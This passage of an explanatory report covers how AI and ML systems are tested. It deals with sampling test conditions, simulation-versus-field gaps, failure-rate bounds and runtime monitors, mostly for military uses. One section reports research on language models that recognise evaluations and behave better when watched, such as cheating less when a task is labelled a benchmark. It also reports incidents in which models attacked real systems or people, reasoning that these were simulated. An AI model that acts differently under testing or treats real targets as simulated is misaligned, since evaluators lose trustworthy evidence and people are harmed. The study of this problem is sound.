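Tests designed to find failures don't show how often a system will fail in use. In the J-turn study, the same controller passed 16.9 percent of trials in the full grid but 28.7 percent in the adaptive search, because the search ran most of its trials near conditions the controller had passed. Fog made up a quarter of the test weather, more than it does on real roads, so neither figure estimates success there.

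As with the fog-prone detector described earlier, the score depends on the mix of cases in the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. It scores 94 percent on a test set with nine cats for every dog, but 86 percent on one with nine dogs for every cat.

The same arithmetic can decide whether a system meets its requirement. Suppose the patrol boat must report 90 percent of intruders, and it reports 99 percent in easy conditions and 60 percent in hard ones:

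| Mix of conditions | Calculation | Intruders reported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60 | 91.2% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 | 79.5% |

The boat meets the requirement in a harbour with the first mix but misses it by more than 10 points in a harbour with the second.

Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the operational design domain. Engineers list the things that can occur and divide each into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. They give each class a probability, which can come from weather records, and describe how the factors depend on one another. For example, low temperatures are more likely in winter. Software then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw test cases at random according to those probabilities.

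*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) tests a model that classifies images of pedestrians, with a stated accuracy of about 95.5 percent. Test sets that gave every class equal weight produced a clearly different figure. Sets that matched how often each attribute occurs came closer to the stated accuracy, and sets that also included dependencies between attributes came closer still. All the images came from the model's training data, so the experiment shows that this kind of sampling can reproduce a developer's figure, but not that the figure would hold in the field.

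Wiesbrock considers the results of combinatorial testing invalid without statistics about the target environment. This is true for estimating an overall success rate. But a finding that the boat misses most intruders when rain and low sun coincide holds however often those conditions occur. Wiesbrock also argues that developers can't correct a single wrong answer in a trained network as they would fix a bug. They can often address a whole class of errors, though, by adding training data or another sensor, or by excluding the condition from the operational design domain.

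Testers can also reuse results from a failure search to estimate the success rate in use. They calculate the success rate in each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs, as in the table above. This works only if they have tested every condition that matters and chosen the scenes within each condition fairly. Testers can't get a fair success rate from scenes that a program selected because the boat failed in them.

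Weighting also lets testers put more effort into hard conditions without distorting the estimate. For the most precise estimate from a fixed number of trials, the number in each condition should be proportional to:

(share of use) × √(success rate × failure rate)

For the boat with the 80/20 mix, this is 0.8 × √(0.99 × 0.01) = 0.080 for easy conditions and 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098 for hard ones. About 55 percent of the trials should therefore be in hard conditions, which make up only 20 percent of use. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error is 1.1 percentage points. An 80/20 split would need about 1,770 trials to match it. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this method, but their printed formula lacks the square root. Without it, 86 percent of the trials would go to hard conditions, and the estimate would be no more precise than with an 80/20 split.

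Even with a perfectly representative sample, a good average can hide a serious weakness, as in the Waymo calculation. Wiesbrock therefore calls for checking each important group separately, such as people with light skin and people with dark skin for a railway system that detects people on the track. Hard operating conditions also need separate checks when failure in them would have serious consequences.

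Expected use is also a poor guide to the conditions a system will face when it has opponents, because they can choose the conditions in which it is weakest. If a harbour's system works poorly in rain, a smuggler could wait for rain, even if it seldom rains there.

### A test matrix for the patrol boat

A test plan therefore needs some tests to find failures and others to estimate success in use. The matrix below is one possible plan for the patrol boat. "Normal" means a clear day with a calm sea, five other vessels and all equipment working.

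| Test | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Normal | 100 |
| Traffic | 10, 20 and 40 other vessels, otherwise normal | 3 × 100 |
| Interactions | Rain or dry, low or high sun, 5 or 40 vessels | 8 × 50 |
| Degraded sensors | Salt on the camera lens, camera off, radar noise or radar off, each in dry weather and in rain | 8 × 50 |
| Lost link | Radio lost for 5 seconds, 1 minute or 10 minutes, during patrol, pursuit or handover to the operator | 9 × 20 |
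| Combined failure | Radio lost for 1 minute during a pursuit, radar off, rain, 40 vessels | 50 |
| Random sweep | All factors drawn at random from their full ranges, in simulation | 3,000 |
| Adapting opponent | Five crews make 20 attempts each to enter unseen, and learn the result each time | 100 |
| Expected use | Scenes drawn from a year of local traffic and weather records | 500 |

The boat must report 90 percent of intruders in the baseline and expected-use tests, and 80 percent in each of the harder conditions where its sensors and radio work. It must never come within 20 metres of another vessel in any test. With a sensor off or the radio lost, the testers should also check that the boat slows down, warns the operator if it can, and sends any delayed reports when the link returns. When the boat can't detect its surroundings well, slowing down and warning the operator is much safer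 than continuing at full speed.

Testers should run the random sweep first, because it may reveal a factor that needs its own row. They should keep the expected-use scenes hidden from the developers until the end. If developers retrain the software on scenes it failed in any row, those scenes become training data, and the testers need new ones to check whether the retraining worked.

The opposing crews' attempts need a different analysis from the other results because the crews learn as they go. Suppose the boat reports 45 of the 50 intrusions when five crews make their first ten attempts each, but only 25 of the 50 in their last ten. The average is 70 percent, but the harbour police should plan for the boat to report 50 percent or fewer, since a real crew could keep practising.

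## When do results from simulation or component tests hold in the field?

The patrol boat's test plan includes 3,000 simulated runs, far more than testers could do at sea. Results from a simulator, or from tests of single parts, hold in the field only if everything that affects them is the same there or differs in ways testers have measured. Testers check this by running some of the same trials in more than one setting and comparing the results.

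### From stored images to a working harbour

Testers usually move through five stages, each closer to real use than the one before. For the patrol boat, they might be:

| Stage | What it adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: the detector labels stored images | Thousands of cases with known answers, at low cost | Whether the boat acts correctly on a correct label |
| Model inside the system: the detector runs on the boat's own computer, in dock | Delays, faulty data formats and conflicts with other software | How the boat's actions change what its sensors pick up next |
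| Simulation: the software steers a simulated boat among simulated vessels | The consequences of each action, including collisions too dangerous to stage | Effects that the simulator's builders left out |
| Mixed live and simulated trials: the real boat sails and reacts to simulated intruders on its radar | Real waves, engines and radio links | Whether the real radar would have picked up the intruder |
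| Live operation: police operators use the boat in the harbour | Users' workload, habits and trust, and events nobody thought to simulate | How often rare failures happen, because there are few trials |

The earlier stages are still needed alongside the later ones. If the boat misses an intruder at sea, the fault might be in the camera, the detector or the tracking software. Testing with a stored image checks the detector by itself. Simulators can be too easy, as the underwater robot's noise-free one was, or too hard, as the J-turn simulator probably was in the trials with the shortest wait.

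### Why good parts can make a poor system

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone system with three parts in a chain. A detector finds people and vehicles in video, a tracker follows each one from frame to frame, and mapping software works out their positions on the ground.

Suppose each of the three parts succeeds on 95 percent of targets in its own test. The whole chain then succeeds on about 86 percent (0.95³) if the parts fail independently, 95 percent if they all fail on the same targets, and 85 percent if no two fail on the same target. These figures assume that each part works as well in the chain as it did alone. If one works worse, the result can fall below 85 percent. For example, a tracker tested on hand-marked positions may do much worse with the detector's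 positions, which jump about and sometimes disappear.

In the drone example, most of the detector's errors occurred near the edges of the picture. The detector's overall score gives these errors the same weight as any others. But new targets enter the picture at its edges, so the tracker may start late on many of them.

In US defence programmes, contractors, developmental testers and operational testers usually belong to different organisations, and the contractor's data are typically proprietary. Seif and colleagues propose that developers at least share summaries, such as a map of where in the image errors occur, and record how realistic each test was.

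### The same policies in simulation and on real cars

Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, ran the same learned driving policies in three settings without retraining them. The first was a simple simulation in which cars carried out every command instantly. The second was a digital twin, a more detailed simulation that included sensor errors and imperfect controls and was fitted to records from real cars. The third was a physical lab with cars 22 centimetres long.

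Each run lasted 18 seconds and had three cars. The researchers tested each of three trained policies three times from each of three sets of starting positions, which gave 27 runs per setting.

| Average result | Simulation | Digital twin | Physical lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars, per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Distance driven outside the lane, per 100 m | 46.0 m | 38.8 m | 41.1 m |
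| Distance from the lane's centre | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent in the lab as in the simulation, but the other measures differed by no more than about 12 percent. A tester who looked only at speed and lane keeping would have thought the simulation fairly accurate.

The simulation and the twin differed in control as well as realism. In the simulation, the policy's commands went straight to the car, but in the twin and the lab a separate controller first turned them into a smooth path. Beerwerth and colleagues credit this controller with the better lane keeping in the twin and the lab. It may also have caused some of the extra collisions, because the policies had trained without it. Comparing the twin with the lab is cleaner because both used the same controller.

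That comparison is less precise. Together, the cars covered only about 40 metres per run, so the collision rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions in total. Results also varied widely between runs. If the 27 runs in each setting were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the twin and the lab would run from just below zero to about 5 collisions per 100 metres. The evidence for an increase from the simple simulation to the lab is much stronger.

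The policies also had to drive on unfamiliar roads, because they had trained only at an intersection and the test map added a highway loop with ramps. The paper calls this change of scenario "domain shift" and the change from simulation to twin to lab "environment shift", but it doesn't separate their effects. Beerwerth and colleagues reason that the new roads were present in all three settings, so the remaining differences between the twin and the lab must come mainly from the environment. They also cite their earlier finding that new roads did little harm.

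This reasoning doesn't rule out an interaction. A policy might handle an unfamiliar ramp when the car responds instantly, and a familiar intersection when the car responds late, but crash on an unfamiliar ramp when the car responds late. The paper's environment shift includes any such effect. Running the policies at the original intersection in all three settings would show its size.

The lab results also apply only to light traffic. In early physical trials with five cars, collisions were so frequent that the researchers repeatedly had to step in, so they limited the study to three cars. The gap between simulation and lab could be larger with more cars. The lab is itself a simplified model of a road, because an overhead camera supplies every car's position and the cars drive at less than 2 metres per second.

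### Checking a simulator

Testers can check a simulator by running the same scenes in simulation and in the real world, then comparing the results separately for each measure. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept. A simulator passes for a measure if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

The digital twin shows why the limit matters. Suppose testers accept a difference of 10 percent from the lab, and treat the runs as independent:

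- The twin's speed was between about 3 and 8 percent too high, so it passes.
- Both lane measures were within 7 percent on average, but the runs are too few to rule out differences of more than 15 percent. These measures need more runs.
- The collision rate in the lab was more than twice the twin's, so testers should not use the twin to predict collisions.

An ordinary significance test would mislead testers here. It would show a significant difference in speed, though that difference is too small to matter, and no significant difference in collisions, which matter most. With few enough live trials, almost any simulator would pass such a test.

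Simulated and real averages can also agree by accident. For example, a simulated patrol boat and a real one might both report 80 percent of intruders, but the simulated boat misses them in rain and the real one misses them in heavy traffic. Developers who relied on the simulator would work on the wrong problem. Testers can find such differences by comparing results scene by scene. They also need live trials near the limits of the conditions they plan to simulate, since good agreement with five vessels is only weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate with forty.

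A simulator that gets success rates wrong may still rank systems correctly. Guru and colleagues tested five robot-arm policies among distractors, and the policies ranked the same in simulation and on real arms. Such a simulator can help a buyer choose between two systems, but not decide whether either one meets a required success rate of 80 percent.

### Combining cheap and costly trials

Multi-fidelity testing combines many cheap trials with a few realistic ones. Seif and colleagues want testers to treat simulations, contractor tests and live trials as one body of evidence. They point out that testers then have to measure how the settings differ and how those differences affect performance. Their paper is a proposal and does not give a formula, but a simple one is:

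estimate = live result + (simulated result on all scenes − simulated result on the live scenes)

For example, testers simulate 5,000 randomly drawn harbour scenes, and the simulated boat reports 86 percent of intruders. They then stage a random 50 of those scenes at sea. The real boat reports 40 of the 50 intruders, or 80 percent. In the same 50 scenes, the simulated boat reports those 40 and five more, or 90 percent. These scenes were slightly easier than average for the simulated boat, so the estimate for the real boat across all 5,000 scenes is 80 + (86 − 90) = 76 percent.

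An estimate from the 50 live trials alone would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 8 points, which would otherwise take 88 live trials. The simulator overestimates performance, but this doesn't bias the combined estimate, because the same error appears in both simulated figures and cancels out.

The gain depends on how closely the simulated and live results match from scene to scene. If they were unrelated, the margin would grow to about 14 points, and the testers would do better to ignore the simulator. The live scenes also need to be a fair sample of all the scenes, because testers who go to sea only on calm days learn nothing about the simulator's errors in storms.

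### An AI pilot in simulation and in the air

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved AI pilots from simulation to live flight. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulation gave the agent exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't provide. In December 2022, AI agents began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an Air Force F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit has since started flight tests in Florida with an AI agent in control.

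Live flight adds turbulence, delays and sensor errors, but allows far fewer trials than simulation. Safety pilots also make the results harder to interpret. If a pilot takes over in 5 of 20 flights, nobody knows how many of those five would have crashed. Testers can replay the five situations in a simulator and let the agent continue. Before trusting the results, they should check that the simulator reproduces the 15 flights without a takeover.

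### Assumptions that agents strain

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them. They argue that language-model agents weaken all eight when used in military command and control, which covers planning operations and directing forces.

| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders of the same type, such as moving a unit, can have very different consequences |
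| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | The agent may gain new tools or helper agents after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | The agent's memory carries over from one trial to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | That memory changes the agent's behaviour without a new software version |
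| The objective stays the same | The agent breaks its goal into smaller goals and may change their priority |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Separate agents can produce valid plans that conflict |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent acts too fast, or too opaquely, for the operator to step in |

Repeatability matters because the usual margins of error require independent trials. If the results of 100 trials have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, they contain as much information as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17, independent trials. Testers can restore independence by erasing the agent's memory before each trial, but the results then describe a new agent rather than one with six months of notes. They could instead save copies of the agent's memory at several ages and start trials from each copy.

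Richard and colleagues also argue that independence is less credible because each step of a run depends on the one before. This dependence makes results vary more, so two headquarters may get different plans from the same information, but separate runs can still be independent. Testers can measure the variation by running more trials.

An unstable objective makes scoring difficult. Suppose a commander tells an agent to keep a supply route open, and the agent starts to treat "keep the trucks moving" as its goal. It may then send trucks into an ambush. A test that counts only deliveries would reward this behaviour unless the test included an ambush. A fixed scoring rule can also penalise an agent for sensibly closing the route.

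Components that pass separate tests can still fail when combined. For example, two planning agents may each assign the same tanker aircraft to a different mission. Each plan is workable on its own, and both would pass separate tests, but the tanker can't do both jobs.

Most of these problems also affect ordinary software. Parallel programs can give different results from the same inputs, and databases fill up even when the software version stays the same. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. But ordinary software doesn't usually revise its own goals or choose its own sources of information.

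Human teams do both, and they also learn between exercises, vary from day to day and produce conflicting plans, yet armed forces routinely test and deploy them. Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because testers can copy an agent, reset it and give it the same problem a thousand times. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, as the clusters of Waymo incidents suggest, while officers' mistakes vary more. Agents can also take many more actions than people before anyone notices an error.

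The assumptions are therefore a useful checklist, but they don't show that agents are untestable or that every agent violates all eight. An agent with a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory avoids several of these problems. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain on these assumptions from the properties of agents and test methods, and that nobody has tested it empirically.

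### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can also detect that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. Testers would also need to know how often the same thought occurs in real work. A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

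Recognition invalidates a test result only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of runs it takes for tests and 20 percent of runs it takes for real. It recognises 95 percent of tests, and mistakes real work for a test 10 percent of the time:

- In testing, it breaks the rule in 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 percent of runs.
- In use, it breaks the rule in 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 20, or about 18 percent of runs.

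More trials would not help, because they would only measure the 2 percent more precisely.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes these results as very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) likewise reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour.

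Models can also do worse in tests than in the field. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. A model's belief about what a test measures may therefore affect the results more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

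Since the direction of the effect varies, testers can't subtract a standard amount from a test score and need to measure the effect for each model. The blogger cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for not doing this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, but according to the post it gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

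A model can also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation.

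People and ordinary products sometimes behave differently in tests than in normal use. Learner drivers take more care with an examiner in the car. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Investigators could look for the code Volkswagen's engineers had written, but a language model's response to tests comes from training and has no separate piece of code to find.

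Comparing tests with real use, as the emissions researchers did, also works for language models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages from real past conversations. TechNews 科技新報's *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) explains that the model is less likely to recognise a test because these messages look like ordinary use. But the users in those conversations were replying to an older model, and ordinary conversations rarely contain the dangerous situations that safety tests are meant to cover.

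## How much testing is enough, and what if it cannot be had?

Enough trials without a failure can show that a system's failures are probably rarer than some limit, though no number of trials can prove that it never fails. The rarer the failures have to be, the more trials are needed, and for the most dangerous failures the number can reach millions or billions. If that many trials cannot be run, users have to limit what the system does, add safeguards or do without it.

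### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300.

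| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The invented patrol boat must never come within 20 metres of another vessel. If it meets this requirement in all 500 expected-use trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6 percent. At ten patrols a day, a rate that high would still mean about 22 near misses a year.

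A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A boat that fails once in a thousand patrols has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, which rules out a 1 percent failure rate equally well but rejects the good boat only about 8 percent of the time. They have to choose the plan beforehand, because if they repeat the 299-trial test up to five times and report only a run without failures, a boat with a 1 percent failure rate has a 22 percent chance of passing.

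### When testers can pool trials

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose testers spread 300 trials evenly over 20 conditions, such as fog or a crowded harbour, and see no failures. Each condition then has only 15 trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 18 percent.

A boat that failed in 18 percent of foggy trials and never in other conditions would have an average failure rate of 0.9 percent, which is within the overall bound. It would have a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. In a harbour with fog on half of all days, it would fail on 9 percent of patrols. To bound the failure rate at 1 percent in every condition, testers would need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 5,980 in total.

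Testers can pool trials from different conditions if they need only the average failure rate and have sampled conditions in proportion to expected use. They can also pool them if they have good reason to think the failure rate is the same in every condition. For example, a boat that steers by radar alone should do as well at night as by day.

A lack of failures doesn't justify pooling day and night trials. If a boat failed 1 percent of the time by day and 10 percent at night, it would still have an 18 percent chance of completing 15 day trials and 15 night trials without a failure. Testers learn more from a graded measure, such as the boat's closest distance to other vessels. If that distance has the same average and spread by day and by night, pooling is easier to defend.

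Partial pooling is a compromise in which a statistical model estimates how much the conditions differ and assesses each one partly from evidence about the others. But when no condition has produced a failure, the data contain little information about the differences, so the result depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

### What an update does to old evidence

Trials without failures are evidence about the version tested. The 2024 Department of Defense manual warns that even retraining on the same data can produce a different model. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware.

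Some of the old evidence still counts if testers measure how much has changed. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two behave differently, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases in which behaviour differs

Suppose the old version had 10,000 clean trials, which bound its failure rate at 0.03 percent. Testers then run both versions on 30,000 recorded scenes and find no difference, which bounds the share of scenes where they differ at 0.01 percent. The new version's failure rate is then at most about 0.04 percent. Confidence in this figure is at least 90 percent rather than 95, because either bound could be wrong. A fresh test would need about 7,500 clean trials to reach the same bound. Replaying recordings requires no sea trials, and testers don't need to know the correct answer for each scene.

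This works only for small updates. Developers usually update a model to change its decisions, and every changed decision counts against the bound, even if it is an improvement. Testers then have to check the changed cases one by one or start again.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence testers can collect about each version. A team that runs 100 trials a day can reach a bound of 0.1 percent if updates arrive every 30 days, but only 3 percent if they arrive daily.

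### What US defence guidance asks for

The 2024 manual leaves test organisations to define how much testing is adequate and doesn't set a number of trials. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operation. The independent test set must include unfamiliar cases and should grow over time. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. None of this yet applies to reinforcement learning or generative AI.

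The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, from February 2025, states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers can't try every situation, so they have to estimate performance between and beyond the points they test. For an aircraft, physics helps to justify those estimates. Learned models have no comparable theory, and developers may keep retraining them. The guidebook therefore gives testers a list of questions in four steps, including:

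| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Do the data cover the conditions in which the system will work? Has anyone checked them for tampering? |
| Model | Does the model do much worse on test data than on training data? How does it respond to small changes in its input? |
| Whole system | Do the plans measure worst-case as well as average behaviour? Do they test the monitor that is meant to prevent undesired behaviour? |
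| Fielded system | Is there a plan to track changes in performance? Will the staff and equipment for retraining and retesting still be there? |

The list has no pass marks, and the guidebook says not every program will need to answer every question. The list is most useful for finding gaps in a test plan.

Neither document seems to have been replaced. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, includes changes up to July 2026 and still shows the 2024 manual without amendment. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* runs to April 2026 and has no guide to AI testing newer than the February 2025 guidebook. But the log is incomplete, since it also omits the department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

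### Aviation and road vehicles

Civil aviation starts with a target failure rate. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop. Engineers therefore combine tests with backup systems, analysis of how parts can fail, and strict control over how developers write software.

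The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting this approach to machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions and estimate how well the model will do on new data. The guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them, but not reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed, more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

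Safety limits for road vehicles are also hard to verify by testing alone. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible limit. Showing that vehicles meet it would take 30 million test hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. The draft of the UN rules adopted in June 2026 therefore combined track and road tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after launch. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and federal regulators act mainly after launch, through investigations and recalls.

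### Substitutes for missing evidence

When users can't get enough evidence for everything a system might do, they can narrow its operational design domain. If the patrol boat's testers keep only 5 of their 20 conditions and divide the 300 trials among them, each condition gets 60 clean trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate drops from about 18 percent to about 5. California imposed such a limit in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had entered construction zones. But conditions can change during a task, so a boat approved only for clear weather still has to notice when fog arrives and get home safely. Opponents can also wait for conditions outside the domain, and a domain that is too narrow may leave few tasks the boat can perform.

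Staged fielding starts with limited capability and adds more as evidence accumulates. The boat might first only advise an operator, then steer by day with a crew on board, and later patrol alone. If 300 trials without a failure bound its failure rate at 1 percent, 3,000 patrols without a failure would lower the bound to 0.1 percent. But if the true rate is 1 percent, the crews will face about 30 failures during those patrols. An early stage may also lack conditions that matter later. Patrols from May to August provide little evidence about how the boat handles winter storms, and using it only to give advice doesn't show how other vessels would respond to its steering.

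Another safeguard is a monitor that hands control to a simpler system when the learned model seems unreliable. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this runtime assurance. The monitor might check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. For example, suppose the boat's model fails 1 percent of the time. The monitor catches 90 percent of those failures but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of other cases, and the backup fails 2 percent of the time when it takes over. The overall failure rate is:

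(0.01 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.90 × 0.02) + (0.99 × 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.22%

The monitor cuts failures by almost four-fifths, and false alarms cause nearly half of those that remain. The failure rate is higher if the backup performs poorly in the same scenes as the model. If the backup failed half the time in those scenes, the overall rate would be 0.65 percent.

According to the guidebook, runtime assurance makes testing harder because testers also have to check the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. Evidence about the monitor is especially hard to get. To show that it catches at least 90 percent of failures, testers need to see it catch 29 independent failures without missing any. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would take about 2,900 trials to produce that many failures.

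Human checks can fail because people trust a system too much or too little. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They expect it to be a particular problem with models that present precise coordinates and ranked targets in fluent prose. People also need time to check. There were about 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war in Iran. If ten officers split the work around the clock, they would have about 14 minutes per target at that pace, and less than three at 5,000 targets a day.

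Too little trust can also prevent testers from collecting evidence. When DARPA moved its AI pilots from simulation to a real aircraft, safety pilots often switched off the AI because of the novel manoeuvres that had impressed people in simulation. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. His 2025 CNAS report, *Safe and Effective*, recommends involving operators early in development and making the system's choices easier for them to understand.

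Monitoring in use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, but only after they occur. Under the 2024 manual, testers should support alerts, ways to disengage the system and the option of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Detection can also be slow. By the 3/n rule, if an update raises the boat's failure rate to 1 percent, users need about 300 patrols for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes a month at ten patrols a day. Some failures never appear in the log, such as when neither the boat nor anyone else notices an intruder.

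### The dispute over pace

The Department of War (2026) argued for faster fielding in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, with feedback from operators "within days not years". It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

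The best argument for this approach is that real users and opponents do things that no test range can reproduce. Delaying a better version also prolongs the errors it would prevent. If a military uses a system 10,000 times a year and a new version would cut its error rate from 4 to 2 percent, six months of extra testing would mean about 100 additional errors. Retired Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar point to an audience at CNAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that without updates, AI will "go stale" and opponents will corrupt it. In wartime, he suggested, qualified people in individual units might test updates instead of sending them to a central facility.

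Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of the old barriers, but argue that it now has to build the capacity to evaluate what it fields. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to provide AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but put no office in charge of it and directed no funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators will avoid a model if nobody knows how it fails.

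According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status. The demonstrations were supposed to show that fast, repeated trials were producing useful systems. Without results, outsiders can't tell whether the strategy is working.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Shanahan also warned that rushing AI into the field to keep up with China would be "risky", because some systems would not work as intended. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended testing earlier and more iteratively, with continuing input from users. The department fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1.

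Early fielding provides evidence only if somebody records how often people used the system and what happened each time. A thousand uses don't bound the failure rate if failures weren't reliably recorded. The main benefit of moving fast therefore depends on having people and tools for evaluation, although they could work in the field instead of at a test range.

The amount of testing needed before use also depends on how much harm a failure could do. A personnel office can correct a badly drafted letter, so it can reasonably learn by using a system early, but a targeting system's error can kill people and can't be corrected afterwards. Wallin likewise wants testers to treat administrative software very differently from weapons, partly so that the rules for weapons don't slow everything else down.

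### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

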